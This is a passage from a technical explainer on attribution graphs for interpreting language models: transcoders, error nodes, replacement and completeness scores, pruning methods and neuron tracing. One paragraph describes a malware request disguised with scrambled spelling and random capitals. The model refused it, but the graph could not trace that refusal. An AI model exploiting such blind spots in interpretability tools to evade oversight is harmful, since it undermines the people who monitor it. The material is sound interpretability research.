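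The subtraction is correct here because B and C don't feed each other. For the edge from E to T, the intermediate nodes are A, B and C, and A feeds the other two. The full gradient from E to T is 9, and the three products are 7, 4 and 3. Subtracting them gives −5, but the direct weight is 1. Routes that run through A and then B or C are included in two products, so the formula subtracts them twice. Pythia doesn't have this problem because the attention and MLP sublayers in each layer run in parallel, so neither feeds the other. In a model such as GPT-2, where the MLP takes attention's output as input, at least one gradient in each product would have to exclude routes through other intermediate nodes.

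The attribution formulas for transcoders don't need this correction because they multiply a component's own output by the vector that reads it, which gives the direct contribution. Marks and colleagues also have to take gradients through real MLPs, so their edge scores are approximations.

Marks and colleagues can also combine several prompts into one graph. If the sentences follow a template, they keep each token position separate and average the scores over examples. For other text, they first add up each feature's effects across all positions, so the feature appears only once in the graph. This makes general patterns easier to see, but two neighbouring edges may come from different sentences, so the chain they form may not have occurred in any of them.

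### Contribution to the target or to the next node

Algorithm 2, IPE, and Marks and colleagues all measure edges by their contribution to the final target, T. The edge from A to C is how much A contributes to T through C. Ameisen and colleagues use local edges, which measure how much one node contributes to the next, regardless of how much of that contribution reaches T.

In the worked example, the two measures differ for two edges, E to A and A to C:

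| Edge | Contribution to the next node | Contribution to T through that edge |
|---|---|---|
| E to A | 2 | 7 |
| E to B | 1 | 1 |
| A to B | 3 | 3 |
| A to C | 2 | 3 |
| Edges into T | 1, 1, 4, 3 | 1, 1, 4, 3 |

To convert a local edge into a contribution to the target, we multiply it by the ratio of score to activation at the node it enters. For A, this ratio is 7/2 = 3.5, the gradient of T with respect to A over all routes. For C it is 3/2 = 1.5, and for B it is 1, so the edges into B are the same in both columns.

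Local edges don't depend on the target, so a single graph can serve several output logits. They also avoid the gap that appeared when the search followed A to E on one path but not on another, because each feature's inputs need to be calculated only once. But a large local edge may be irrelevant to the output. For example, a component might add 50 to a feature that barely affects the predicted token.

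Local edges into different features aren't directly comparable either. Suppose we double A's encoder vector and halve its decoder vector. A's activation doubles from 2 to 4, but it still writes (1, 2) to the stream, so the rest of the network behaves as before. The local edge from E to A also doubles, from 2 to 4, while its contribution to T remains 7. A researcher who wants to reduce a graph of local edges to its important parts therefore can't just keep the largest edges, and has to calculate each node's influence on the output separately.

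## Error nodes: what the graph leaves unexplained

In the graph merged from the six stored paths, T has a score of 9, but its incoming edges add up to only 7. An error node represents such a gap in the graph. Dunefsky and colleagues say in one sentence that researchers can add error nodes to account for transcoder error and missing paths, following the approach of Marks and colleagues, but they give no formula.

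There are two kinds of error node. A reconstruction error node holds a vector, the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. A remainder error node holds a single number, a node's attribution minus the sum of its incoming edges. We can measure the vector before tracing begins, but the number depends on which paths the search found.

### The vector a dictionary misses

Marks and colleagues write each activation vector x that they pass through an SAE as:

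x = sum of (feature activation × feature vector) + bias + ε(x)

The error term ε(x) is the part of x that the SAE doesn't reconstruct, so the equation is exact however bad the SAE is. In the Pythia-70M SAEs, the errors account for 1 to 15% of the variance in x. Each error is a node in the graph, alongside the features.

For a transcoder, the error is MLP(x) − TC(x). The real MLP adds this vector to the residual stream along with TC(x), so the usual attribution formula applies. If f is the propagated feature vector on some path, the error's attribution is f · error.

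Suppose the layer-2 MLP in the worked example writes (7.6, 0), but B and C together write only (7, 0). The error vector is then (0.6, 0). T reads the first coordinate, so the error node raises its value from 9 to 9.6. An error of (0, 5) would be much longer but would add nothing to T, although it would add 5 to a target that reads the second coordinate. The length of an error vector is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a particular target.

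Anthropic's graphs have an error node for every layer and token position. These nodes send edges forward but receive none, so Ameisen and colleagues say they “pop out of nowhere”. A backward trace has to stop when it reaches one, as it would at a token embedding, but without having reached a word of the prompt.

The real error depends on earlier components, since a different residual stream would change both the MLP's output and the transcoder's approximation of it. Anthropic's method treats the error as another quantity fixed at its value on the prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes that a model corrected with these error terms behaves like the original only on the input they came from. Marks and colleagues instead allow edges into error nodes and estimate those edges with gradients. This lets them trace through an error to the features that influenced it, although the step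 through the error remains uninterpretable.

### The number left over

The merged graph from the search has these remainders:

| Node | Attribution | Sum of incoming edges | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A | 6 | 6 | 0 |

T's remainder of 2 comes from the paths T, A, E and T, E, which contribute 1 each and which the search dropped in the first round. B's remainder of 1 comes from the path T, B, E. The embedding E is a source, so it has no inputs to check. Its score of 6 and the two remainders add up to T's value of 9.

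The total always comes out right, whatever the search missed. Every node except T has outgoing edges that add up to its own score, so when we add up all the remainders, the scores in the middle of the graph cancel:

sum of remainders = value of the target − sum of the sources' scores

If the search had stopped after one round, the graph would contain only T, B and C. Their remainders would be 2, 4 and 3, which also add up to 9, so recovering the total only confirms the arithmetic. B and C would have remainders simply because nobody had traced those nodes any further.

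With the reconstruction error of 0.6 included, T's value is 9.6. Its incoming edges still add up to 7, so its remainder is 2.6. We can't tell from the remainder alone how much the search omitted and how much is the transcoder's error. If we give the reconstruction error its own node, with an edge of 0.6 to T, the remainder falls back to 2. Using both kinds of error node therefore separates what the search omitted from the transcoder's error.

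A program could also separate the two causes during the search, because it scores every candidate before discarding most of them. In the first round, it discarded A and E, which had attributions of 1 each. A running total of discarded attributions would show that pruning explains 2 of the 2.6 and that the other 0.6 has another cause. Someone who has only the finished list of paths can't work this out.

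### What a remainder can absorb

Besides omitted paths and transcoder error, a remainder includes any biases that the program doesn't count as sources. The toy feature with a bias of −0.5 had an attribution of 2. Without a node for the bias, the feature's incoming edges add up to 4, so its remainder is −2. A remainder also includes the contributions of attention heads that the search never scores. For example, a program that followed the 2024 algorithm exactly as printed would put the contributions of heads in the feature's own layer into the remainder.

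A wrong LayerNorm scale also changes the remainder. Suppose T reads the stream through a LayerNorm whose correct scale is 1, but a program uses 1.1. In the graph built from the six stored paths, the edges into T then add up to 7.7, and T's remainder falls from 2 to 1.3, which makes the graph look more complete. In the graph with every path, the edges into T would add up to 9.9 and the remainder would be −0.9, although no path is missing.

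Larger mistakes are easier to spot. The inverted LayerNorm ratio was 13 times too large in the GPT-2 example, so using it would give a node with all its inputs present a remainder of −12 times its attribution. Checking remainders on a small graph that includes every path is a good way to find bugs, because a correct program that treats reconstruction errors and biases as sources should leave no remainder.

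We can infer less from a small remainder than from a large one, because positive and negative omissions can cancel. Suppose the transcoder overshoots, with B and C writing (7, 0) when the real layer-2 MLP writes (5, 0). T's value is then 7, and its edges from B and C also add up to 7. Its remainder is therefore zero, even though the graph omits two paths that contribute 1 each and a reconstruction error of −2. Recording positive and negative omissions separately would prevent this cancellation.

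### What leaves no remainder

A remainder measures whether the attributions add up under the method's own rules, so it doesn't reflect anything those rules exclude. In the two-vector LayerNorm example, the frozen attributions added up exactly to the output but wrongly predicted the effect of a deletion. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar problem in practice. Their local replacement model matches the original model's activations exactly on the prompt but often mispredicts the size of a perturbation's effect. They suspect that the missing normalization denominators are the cause.

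Freezing the attention patterns also adds nothing to the error nodes, so even a graph of the "Aunt Sally" prompt with no error wouldn't show why the heads attended where they did.

The graph also leaves out inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar people and questions suppress them. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features have zero activation, so they don't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about known people with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair.

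Ameisen and colleagues list the gap between what features represent and what people think they represent as another major source of error. While studying addition, they first thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The attributions were the same under either label, and no node in the graph records this kind of error.

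### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph runs through error nodes, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines them precisely. The first step in computing both scores is to divide the absolute value of each edge by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same node, so that each node's inputs add up to 1.

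The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from non-error nodes, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.

The replacement score is the probability that a random walk backward from the output ends at a token embedding rather than an error node, the only other place it can end. Each step goes to an input with probability equal to that input's share. In the complete graph of the worked example with an error of 0.6, the only error edge goes straight to T, so the score is 9/9.6, or about 0.94.

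The replacement score is much stricter than the completeness score on long chains. Suppose an output depends on a chain of five nodes, including the output itself, and each gets 10% of its input from an error node. The completeness score is 0.9, but a walk has a 0.9 chance of missing the error nodes at each of the five steps, so the replacement score is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

This probably explains a difference between two kinds of transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues give scores for one prompt that their 18-layer model completes with “telephone”:

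| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The nodes are about equally complete in both graphs, but many more paths end in errors when each layer has its own transcoder. On another prompt, the average path length was 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Raising 0.80 to the power 2.3 gives 0.60, and 0.78 to the power 3.7 gives 0.40, both close to the replacement scores. Combining two prompts is only a rough check, but it suggests that cross-layer transcoders score better largely because their paths are shorter. Across 260 prompts, switching to cross-layer transcoders improved the average scores more than any other change to the method. Larger dictionaries also helped, with diminishing returns.

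Both scores use absolute values, so error nodes that contribute 5 and −5 both count against the graph, even though they would cancel in a remainder.

When Ameisen and colleagues remove nodes to make a graph readable, they count the removed nodes as errors and recalculate the scores. For a prompt about an invented acronym, the completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27. Like a remainder, a score calculated this way doesn't separate what the dictionary missed from what the researchers left out.

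### How large the errors are

The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token. Its normalized reconstruction error is about 11.5%. The model has MLPs in 17 layers, so its graphs contain 17 error nodes per token alongside those 88 features, and roughly one node in six has no interpretation before any pruning. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a dictionary with 30 million features has an error of 21.7%, with 235 features active per token.

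Zhuo and colleagues report figures for an open model, Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. They trained four cross-layer transcoders that differ in how they decide which features are active. JumpReLU gives every feature its own threshold. Per-layer TopK keeps the ten strongest features in each layer, while cross-layer TopK keeps the 360 strongest across all layers. Cross-layer BatchTopK picks the strongest across a whole batch of tokens during training and uses fixed thresholds afterward. The scores are averages over 100 prompts, and the unexplained variance is the squared reconstruction error as a share of the variance in the MLP outputs:

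| Method | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

By the replacement score, about 40% of the influence on the output begins at an error node. But the average node gets only about 10% of its input from errors, even though the transcoders miss more than a quarter of the variance. Part of each error vector probably points in directions that don't affect later features, like the error of (0, 5) in the worked example. Nodes also get input from embeddings, which have no reconstruction error.

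The errors vary in size across layers. With per-layer TopK, the unexplained variance is 5 to 12% in the first few layers but more than 40% in layers 15 to 19. Cross-layer TopK uses more of its features in these layers, but this lowers their error by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. These are middle layers, where Ameisen and colleagues find the more abstract features, so the errors may be largest where a reader most needs an explanation.

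Adding features reduces the error slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the size of the dictionary lowers the unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features lowers it by about 9%. At the first rate, halving the unexplained variance would take a dictionary about 76 times as large. They fitted the trend over only a fourfold range of sizes, so the exact number is unreliable, but larger dictionaries alone are unlikely to eliminate error nodes soon.

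These figures are averages over ordinary text, and results on a single prompt can be far worse. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and random capitals. The model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words in the graph was an error node, so they couldn't trace the refusal features back to anything in the request. They aren't surprised, because the prompt looks little like the text the transcoder learned from. But it's an awkward weakness for a safety tool, because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write strange prompts.

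### Why not leave the errors out?

Error nodes are unreadable, which limits how much the graph explains, but they let it describe the right activations and show where the explanation is incomplete. If the error terms are dropped and the transcoders replace the MLPs outright, small errors feed into later layers and grow. When Ameisen and colleagues did this with their best dictionary for the 18-layer model, the result had the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. A graph of that model would have no unreadable nodes, but on the other half of the prompts it would explain a different answer.

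To measure how much a circuit depends on its errors, Marks and colleagues removed different groups of error nodes from their circuits for subject–verb agreement by replacing each node with its average value. Removing the errors of the residual stream SAEs severely disrupted the model, while removing the errors for MLP and attention outputs did less damage. This makes sense, since an SAE on the residual stream has to reconstruct everything that all earlier layers have written, and whatever it misses is lost to all later layers, while an MLP's error is only one term in the stream. Transcoders don't reconstruct the stream either, so their errors are probably more like those for MLP and attention outputs.

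### Worse dictionaries, smaller circuits

A more serious objection is that error nodes make worse dictionaries score better. Researchers often judge a circuit by how much of the model's performance it recovers with a given number of nodes. When a dictionary gets worse, more information moves out of its features and into the error. A single error node can hold all of it, so the circuit needs fewer nodes to recover the same performance.

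In the extreme case, a transcoder's features never activate and its output is always zero. The error vector is then the whole output of the MLP. A circuit with one error node per layer and token would reproduce the model perfectly without explaining anything about it.

The objection is right about this way of counting, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge part of it. They say it's unfair to compare neurons with SAE errors, because each error has as many dimensions as the residual stream, so they also report results without errors. Two of their other findings suggest that the errors weren't responsible for most of the performance. Removing only a few features from the model destroyed its performance on the task, even when every error stayed in place. And in circuits built with better SAEs, error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect. They suggest using that share as a measure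 of SAE quality, which would reverse the incentive.

The replacement and completeness scores also penalize the transcoder that does nothing, since all the influence through its MLPs would come from error nodes. But a dictionary can score well for the wrong reason. Zhuo and colleagues found that JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction but the second-highest replacement score, which they attribute to its larger number of active features giving the graph more paths that avoid the errors. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* notes that in the limiting case, a graph that uses all of an MLP's neurons has a replacement score of 1.0 because nothing is left to reconstruct, although many of the neurons are hard to interpret. A replacement score is therefore informative only alongside the number of active features and some measure of how interpretable they are.

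Researchers can also avoid error nodes by using fewer dictionaries. On Gemma 9B, an open Google model, they placed just four SAEs on the residual stream, about ten layers apart, and trained a mask to select the features that mattered. Without any error nodes, a circuit of fewer than 20 features recovered 95% of the model's performance on one task. However, such a circuit only shows what the model represented at a few points, not how the roughly ten layers between one SAE and the next computed it.

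### What the errors contain

There is some evidence that errors carry information the model uses, which makes them matter more than random noise would. Researchers studied the residual stream errors in Gemma 2 2B, using the type of circuit that Marks and colleagues introduced. The model had to choose a verb after phrases such as “The girls that the assistants hate”, where the verb has to agree with “girls”, not “assistants”.

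They replaced the errors at the last token with their averages in every layer except the last two. The circuit's faithfulness fell to 0.13, where 1 is the performance of the full model. They then set some SAE features back to their original values to see whether faithfulness would recover. Restoring one feature for plural subjects in layer 18 did nothing. Restoring 25 features in that layer raised faithfulness to about 0.6, and restoring features in layers 18 and 19 raised it to between 0.8 and 0.9. When they restored features in layers 16 to 21, as few as three features were enough for a full recovery.

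The location of the important errors fits this result. Removing errors from four layers at a time did the most damage at layers 14 to 17 and little from layer 18 onward. The errors seem to matter only until the features for the subject's number appear.

The model may build these features gradually over several layers. Each SAE would then receive only an unfinished version, which matches nothing in its dictionary and ends up in the error. If so, a dictionary that covers several layers at once might capture these features. Alternatively, the errors may contain ordinary features that the SAEs failed to learn. This would be a little odd for something as common as verb agreement, especially since the errors in a dozen consecutive layers seem to carry it.

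The repair experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. Features in layer 21 are close to the output, and if they already encode whether the subject is plural, restoring them will fix the answer whatever the errors contained. The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to look for combinations of known features in the error vectors, but the results were inconclusive. All of this evidence comes from one grammatical task in one small model, with SAEs on the residual stream, so errors in a transcoder graph may contain something else.

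## Counting every path at once and pruning afterwards

A path search selects which paths to follow before computing the attributions further back along them. Ameisen and colleagues instead compute every direct edge between active features, use matrix algebra to add up the paths of all lengths, and only then remove the parts that matter least. They compute each edge with the same attribution formula as the 2024 algorithm. The differences they list are cross-layer features, error nodes, a more global pruning step and better tools for viewing the result.

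### The local replacement model

To build a graph for one prompt, they run the model on it and record all the activations. They then assemble a second version of the model with three changes:

1. Transcoder features take the place of the neurons in each MLP.
2. A constant vector at every layer and token adds back whatever the transcoder missed.
3. Attention weights and normalization divisors keep their recorded values.

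This version, the local replacement model, has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on the recorded prompt. It works like one large, fully connected network across all layers and tokens, and its only nonlinearity is the threshold each feature applies to its own input. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

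The graph has four types of node. Token embeddings and error nodes have only outgoing edges, output logits have only incoming edges, and active features have both. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits the output logits to the smallest set of tokens that covers 95% of the next-token probability, up to a maximum of ten. It traces back from each token's unembedding vector minus the average unembedding vector, because raising all logits equally doesn't change the prediction.

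### Cross-layer transcoders

Each feature of a cross-layer transcoder has a separate decoder vector for every MLP output it helps to reconstruct. If x(l) is the stream at layer l, then:

feature activations a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) x(l))

reconstructed MLP output ŷ(l) = sum over layers k ≤ l of W_dec(k→l) a(k)

Training minimizes the squared error summed over all layers, plus this penalty:

λ × sum over features of tanh(c × length of the feature's decoder vectors × activation)

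The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty comes closer to counting the active features than to adding up their activations. The penalty includes the decoder length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors to match.

The main benefit of cross-layer features is that they remove repetition. In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows at every layer, so the model must keep amplifying old information to stop normalization from shrinking it. With a separate transcoder for each layer, every round of amplification appears as another feature. On the prompt “Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:”, the per-layer graph had a path of length 7 made up only of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer graph needed only features in layer 1. Shorter chains also have fewer places where a missing feature can cut off the trace.

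But the simpler graph may be wrong about how the model works. On the same prompt, the per-layer features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph doesn't show. If this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder reaches the right activations by a different mechanism from the model's.

Cross-layer transcoders also have many more parameters, because each feature has roughly half as many decoder vectors as the model has layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9B model would take about 3,800 hours. They found that cross-layer transcoders still matched or outperformed per-layer ones for the same training compute, because they need fewer features.

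### One backward pass for each target

An edge's value is the source's activation times its virtual weight to the target. The method computes all the edges into a feature t at once by sending t's encoder vector backward through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, stopping gradients at MLP outputs.

Let g be the vector that arrives at a particular layer and token. It is a propagated feature vector, summed over all the routes through heads that lead to t. The edges are then:

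edge from a feature = activation × (decoder vector · g)

edge from an embedding or error node = its vector · g

A cross-layer feature has one such product for every layer it writes to before t, and its edge is their sum.

In the worked example, four passes, one each for T, B, C and A, produce all eight edges without requiring a choice of which path to follow.

The number of passes grows linearly with the number of active features, but the number of possible edges grows roughly quadratically and can reach the millions even for a short prompt.

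### Adding up paths of every length

Since local edges into different features aren't directly comparable, Ameisen and colleagues first turn them into the same shares that the replacement and completeness scores use, so that the absolute values of each node's inputs add up to 1. The worked example has these shares:

| Share of | from E | from A | from B | from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's input | 1 | – | – | – |
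| B's input | 1/4 | 3/4 | – | – |
| C's input | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| T's input | 1/9 | 1/9 | 4/9 | 3/9 |

Rescaling a feature changes the edges into it but not these shares.

Let M be the matrix of shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Multiplying M by itself adds up all the two-step paths between each pair of nodes. From A to T, these run through B and C, and their total is 4/9 × 3/4 + 3/9 × 1 = 6/9. M³ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. The influence of every node on every other is the sum of the series:

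influence = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix. The series is finite because every step goes to an earlier component. A's influence on T is 1/9 + 6/9 = 7/9. B's is 4/9, C's is 3/9, and E's is 1.

Multiplying these by T's value of 9 gives 7, 4, 3 and 9, the same scores as in the graph that merged every path. The algebra counts each path once, so the method doesn't have to record prefixes. It also finds features like G, which contributes 10 through twenty routes worth 0.5 each. If there are several output tokens, the method averages a node's influence on them, weighted by their probabilities.

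A node's influence is also the probability that the random walk behind the replacement score passes through it, so the influences of all the nodes add up to the average number of steps in the walk. In the worked example, this is 23/9, or about 2.6.

### What absolute values change

Influence matches the merged graph's scores here only because the example has no negative edges. Suppose that feature V receives +10 from P and −9 from Q, so its activation is 1. V contributes 1 to the target and another feature, W, contributes 2, for a total of 3:

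| Node | Signed contribution to the target | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 0.67 |
| V | 1 | 0.33 |
| P | 10 | 0.18 |
| Q | −9 | 0.16 |

P and Q are by far the most important nodes by signed contribution, but when ranked by influence they only split V's one-third share. Removing P would switch V off and lower the target by 1, so a low score for P seems reasonable. But removing Q would raise V to 10 and the target to 12, an effect that Q's influence of 0.16 does not reflect.

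Ameisen and colleagues mention the option of setting negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values. P would then get all of V's influence and Q none, which is worse for finding out what suppresses V.

Absolute values work better than signed scores when two routes from the same node cancel. In the earlier variant of the worked example where C lowered the target, the edge from E to A was too weak to survive pruning by signed scores. With absolute values, A's influence is still 7/9 because the shares don't depend on sign, so the edge survives. But removing A would change T only from 3 to 2. A node with high influence has strong connections leading to the output, but their effects can cancel, so removing the node may change the output only slightly. Researchers have to check the original signed edges to learn whether a node promotes or suppresses something.

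### Pruning nodes, then edges

Ameisen and colleagues prune in two stages:

1. Rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for 80% of all influence.
2. Recalculate the shares and influences in the smaller graph. Score each edge by its share times the influence of the node it enters, and keep the top edges that account for 98% of the total.

Before pruning, each edge's score in the worked example is again its score in the merged graph divided by 9. For example, the edge from E to A scores 7/9, although its size as a local edge is only 2.

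Their published pseudocode stops before the running total passes the threshold. In the worked example, E and A account for 70% of all influence and adding B brings the total to 87%, so with an 80% threshold it would keep only E and A. The two remaining edges into T would then explain 2 of its 9. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* takes the smallest set that reaches 80%, which includes B and explains 6 of the 9. In a graph with thousands of nodes, the two rules still differ by only one node. The pseudocode also has a line that multiplies the influence matrix and the output weights in the wrong order, which, as written, gives every node an influence of zero.

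Pruning with these thresholds typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, while lowering the completeness score by 20%. This doesn't mean that the model would keep 80% of its performance with only those nodes. The 80% node threshold also doesn't mean that the graph explains 80% of a logit, because one path adds influence to every node along it. Ameisen and colleagues call the choice of thresholds arbitrary and say they set them by hand to balance readability against losing important paths.

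The pseudocode prunes error nodes by the same rule as features. A removed error node still counts as an error in the scores, but the reader can no longer see where it was. In its graphs of an image generator, *DifFRACT* keeps every error node, which makes gaps in the explanation easier to find but adds nodes that nobody can interpret.

Pruning afterward also leaves some scores out of date, because they still include paths through removed nodes. Pruning during the backward pass did better in the earlier comparison on IOI prompts, but that comparison used signed scores and a different kind of graph, so the result may not hold for influence scores.

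### When there are too many features to expand

Computing the full graph becomes impractical for long prompts. The largest Claude 3.5 Haiku dictionary averages 235 active features per token, so a 32-token prompt has about 7,500 active features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build large graphs step by step. They compute the edges into the outputs, estimate every node's influence from the edges found so far, and expand the most influential nodes by computing their incoming edges. They then update the estimates and repeat until they have expanded a set number of nodes. They treat any node they haven't expanded as an error.

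This choice is also greedy, but the method can recover from mistakes that the path search can't. In the worked example, the first pass gives B an influence of 4/9, C 3/9 and A 1/9. At this point, the path search with a beam width of 2 discards the direct path to A, while the adaptive method keeps A in the queue. Expanding B raises A's estimated influence to 4/9, ahead of C, so the method expands A next. Expanding C later raises A's influence to 7/9, but the method doesn't need to expand A again because E's share of A's input is the same on every route.

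Absolute values also restore a guarantee that the path search loses when attributions have mixed signs. Any influence missing from a node's estimate must come from walks that first pass through another unexpanded node. So the true value can exceed the estimate by at most the probability of reaching such a node. After the method expands T and B, the only unexpanded feature besides A is C, with an influence of 3/9. A's true influence can therefore be at most 4/9 + 3/9 = 7/9, which is its exact value in this case.

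The guarantee doesn't cover signed contributions. V itself contributes only 1, so the method may run out of passes before reaching it and miss the edges of +10 and −9. It can also miss a feature like G if it expands none of the twenty features that lead to G.

### The circuit-tracer library

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that carries out this procedure. The library supports per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, and users can set pruning thresholds and node limits. They can also trace any function of the logits, such as the difference between two tokens' logits.

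Memory is a bigger problem than arithmetic, since the transcoders are often much larger than the model they explain. The library leaves the transcoders' decoder vectors on disk until it needs them, so it can trace models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion in earlier open-source work. Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 GB of GPU memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. People without a suitable GPU can trace small models on the website Neuronpedia.

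*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* applied the library to five Qwen-3 models, expanding at most the 7,500 most influential features. Building a graph took seconds for the smallest model and a minute or two for the largest. In one task, the models had to choose between "a" and "an" after phrases such as "Someone who handles financial records is". For this prompt, the largest model's graph contained features for "accountant", which fed into features that promote "an".

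The influence matrix made it possible to measure what fraction of the total flow from the prompt to the output passed through such features, over many prompts and routes at once. When the right answer was "an", the fraction was higher on prompts that the models got right. It was never large, probably because much of the flow passes through general features that only establish that an article should come next. Ranking by influence also favours these general features, so the top-ranked nodes in a graph aren't necessarily the ones that decide between two answers.

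### Tracing neurons without transcoders

Researchers can build the same kind of graph from a model's own MLP neurons, without training transcoders or introducing their reconstruction errors. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders scored much better than neurons on their graph metrics. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison used only neurons whose activations exceeded a fixed threshold, so it didn't test the tracing method on neurons in general.

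The difficulty is that each neuron is nonlinear. In Llama 3.1, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the stream and a gating factor:

activation = (u · x) × (v · x) × σ(v · x)

Here u and v are trained vectors, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Arora and colleagues hold σ, the attention patterns and the normalization divisors at their values on the prompt. This leaves a product of two sums, for which input times gradient gives twice the right answer. If the sums are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but each sum times its gradient is 6, which makes 12 in total. The method therefore halves the gradient at every such product so that the attributions sum to the correct total.

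The resulting linear rule reads the residual stream along a mixture of u and v whose proportions depend on the prompt, so a gated neuron has no fixed encoder vector. A graph of such neurons can be exact for one prompt, but unlike the virtual weights between transcoder features, the weights between neurons don't carry over to other prompts.

#### Choosing the neurons

To select neurons, Arora and colleagues trace the sum of the five highest logits and keep every neuron whose attribution is at least 0.5% of that sum. They let gradients flow through the MLPs at this stage, so a single backward pass gives each neuron's signed contribution over all routes. In the worked example, one pass would give A its full score of 7 without a matrix.

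This takes much less compute than calculating every edge first, but cancellation becomes a problem again. A neuron that raises the output by one route and lowers it equally by another has an attribution of zero, so the method drops it. As written, the rule also drops every neuron with a negative total attribution.

After choosing the neurons, the method calculates the edges between them, this time stopping gradients at the MLPs in between. It then converts these local edges into contributions to the output.

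The main evidence for this way of ranking neurons comes from the subject–verb agreement tests, in which about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the behaviour. Those tests varied the cutoff to get circuits of different sizes, so they don't show that a cutoff of 0.5% is best for another task.

A separate test supports using direct edges. Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons, kept only the strongest connections, and measured how well the original model still performed. Keeping about a tenth of the candidate edges recovered more than 80% of the behaviour. Edges that included indirect routes through other neurons did worse, as we might expect, since the graph already contains those routes.

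#### Grouping and labelling them

The 0.5% rule left 257 neurons for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues then picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as “Texas” and “say a capital”. They also excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand. Some of the labels fit loosely. For example, the description of one neuron in the “Dallas” group refers mainly to Houston. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

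*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. For every neuron in the graph, the system calculates how much each prompt token contributes to it and how much it contributes to each output logit. The system groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and a language model writes candidate descriptions of each group. A second model tries to predict the attributions from each description alone, and the system keeps the description that gives the most accurate predictions.

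Comparing inputs and outputs separately helps avoid grouping neurons that have opposing effects. With 64 groups on the state capitals task, almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects on the output. K-means, a standard clustering method, put such pairs together about 10% of the time.

The automatic descriptions predicted input attributions about as well as human labels, with an average correlation of 0.77 compared with 0.78. They predicted effects on the output better, at 0.81 compared with 0.65. But the system chooses among several candidate descriptions using this same score, which gives it an advantage over a person who writes one label. A person still has to choose the number of groups.

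The pipeline needs no transcoders, so it also runs on Qwen3 32B, which is more than twice the size of the largest model Hanna and colleagues tested.

### Image generators

*DifFRACT* applies the method to FLUX.1, a model that produces an image by removing noise over several steps. At the resolution used, the model has 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions, so expanding every active feature is infeasible. Each graph therefore explains only one transcoder feature, at one position and one step.

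The search starts from that feature and uses at most 1,000 backward passes, which take about 40 minutes on an H100. It ignores edges below a threshold. In each round, it expands the features with the strongest known connections to the target, as the adaptive method for language models does. When the passes run out, it collects the contributions of unexpanded features in truncation error nodes, which it keeps separate from the reconstruction errors.

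The method traces the target's value before the ReLU, so it also works for an inactive feature. A researcher who suspects that a missing feature matters can therefore look for whatever suppressed it, which partly fills a gap in ordinary attribution graphs.

A graph for an image feature starts with about 10,000 nodes, many of which are the same feature at different positions. Adding these together reduces the graph to 900 to 1,000 nodes, though positive and negative contributions from different positions can then cancel. Pruning with thresholds of 80% and 98% removes more than half of the remaining nodes and about 90% of the edges.

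### Comparison with path search

The methods limit their searches in different ways:

| Method | Limit on the search | Size of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Path search of 2024 | N paths in each of L rounds | At most N × L paths |
| Attribution graph for the 18-layer model | All active features, or a set number on long prompts | 55 nodes for one short prompt |
| Neuron tracing in Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons with at least 0.5% of the top five logits | 257 neurons for the Dallas question |
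| *DifFRACT* | 1,000 backward passes | About 400 nodes |

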